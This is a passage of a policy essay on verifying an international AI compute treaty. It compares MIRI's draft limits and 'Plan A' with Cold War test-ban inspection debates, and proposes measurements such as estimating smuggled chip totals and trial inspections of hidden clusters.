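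MIRI's cluster limit would have to shrink just as fast, from 16 chips to about five after one year and to a single H100 after two and a half years. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, and another jump of that size would immediately reduce the limit from 16 chips to two. If AI systems are now speeding up AI research, progress is also likely to be faster than the average from past years.

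For this reason, MIRI's draft bans research that makes general AI models more capable. Training runs between the monitoring threshold and the training ban could use only methods on an approved list. Scher and colleagues admit that banning research is normally a bad idea, but they think it is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Wiesner faced a similar problem with missile defences. An effective defence could have upset the balance between small missile forces, so he wanted the treaty to ban its development.

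Plan A slows algorithmic progress but doesn't stop it. It favors progress from more chips, because a covert project can copy new methods more easily than it can acquire hardware. It still predicts that the tolerable amount of hidden compute will shrink over time. Astral Codex Ten warns that once a university's computers can train a dangerous model, a treaty that doesn't rely on trust becomes impossible, since anyone could hide a few such computers. This is one reason the plan aims to finish its work within a decade or two.

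### Seven inspections or three

Better estimates would not necessarily produce agreement. In the 1963 test-ban talks, Washington wanted seven inspections a year to check whether underground tremors were earthquakes or secret nuclear tests, and Moscow offered three for the same purpose.

Suppose that instruments recorded 70 suspicious tremors in the Soviet Union each year and that inspectors chose at random which ones to visit.

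| Secret tests in a year | Chance of visiting at least one with three inspections | Chance with seven |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 10% |
| 5 | 20% | 42% |

Seven inspections are clearly better than three, but neither number comes close to guaranteeing exposure. A seismologist can calculate these chances, but not whether a 42% risk of exposure would have deterred Moscow or how much five small secret tests would have helped it. Those answers depend on Soviet intentions and the military balance. Depending on how much it thought small tests mattered, a government might have accepted three inspections or rejected even seven.

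In 1960, Wiesner wrote in Daedalus that groups of American scientists disagreed about how extensive the monitoring system had to be. He described Western experts who feared Soviet deception so much that they preferred the arms race to arms reduction with any conceivable inspection. Others wanted more inspection than any country, including the United States, would be willing to pay for.

Frank Blackaby, the director of SIPRI, was blunter in his preface to Krass's book, writing that disagreements about verification often conceal disagreements about whether arms control is desirable at all. The two governments' language fits that explanation. The American arms-control agency called verification "the critical element of arms control", while a Soviet statement objected to carrying it to "absurd lengths".

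Similar motives could affect a compute treaty. An official who dislikes any ceiling can always point to chips that inspectors might have missed, and one who badly wants a treaty can be too relaxed about them. Wiesner advised comparing the remaining risk with the danger of an unrestrained arms race instead of with perfect security. By that standard, someone who expects a race to end in disaster might accept even 3 million hidden chips.

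### Measurements that would help

Researchers could establish some of the disputed facts, such as the share of smuggled chips that outsiders have already discovered. Suppose American investigators have the serial numbers of the 300,000 H100-equivalents in known cases, and inspectors in China then find a random sample of 1,000 smuggled ones. If 250 are on the investigators' list, the discovery rate is 25% and the total is about 1.2 million. If 500 are on the list, the total is 600,000. China would object to handing over serial numbers because they expose its supply routes, but the two sides could compare sealed lists in a way that revealed only the number of matches.

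Governments could also test how well inspectors find hidden clusters by having a friendly country hide some of different sizes. If the inspectors found all 30 hidden clusters of 1,000 chips, governments could be about 95% confident that they would find at least nine out of ten similar ones. A real cheat might hide its chips more carefully than the organisers of a trial, so this figure would be optimistic.

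To track algorithmic progress, researchers could train a model to the same test scores every year and record how many operations it took. Under MIRI's draft treaty, technical staff would do similar work by studying the medium-sized training runs that the treaty still allowed. Negotiators could use the results to decide how quickly to lower the limits.

The hardest quantity to measure is how much a shortage of chips slows research. Companies could give similar teams very different amounts of compute and compare their progress over several months. They would still have to extrapolate from those teams to a covert project with 1/200 as much compute as legal researchers have.

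The answers could change where each proposal falls on Wiesner's curve. If teams with few chips made nearly as much progress as well-equipped ones, Plan A would lose its decade of margin and need limits closer to MIRI's. If inspectors could reliably find clusters of 1,000 chips but nothing smaller, MIRI would have to raise its training limit to about 6 × 10²⁵ operations or accept that a hidden cluster could exceed the current limit in 12 days.
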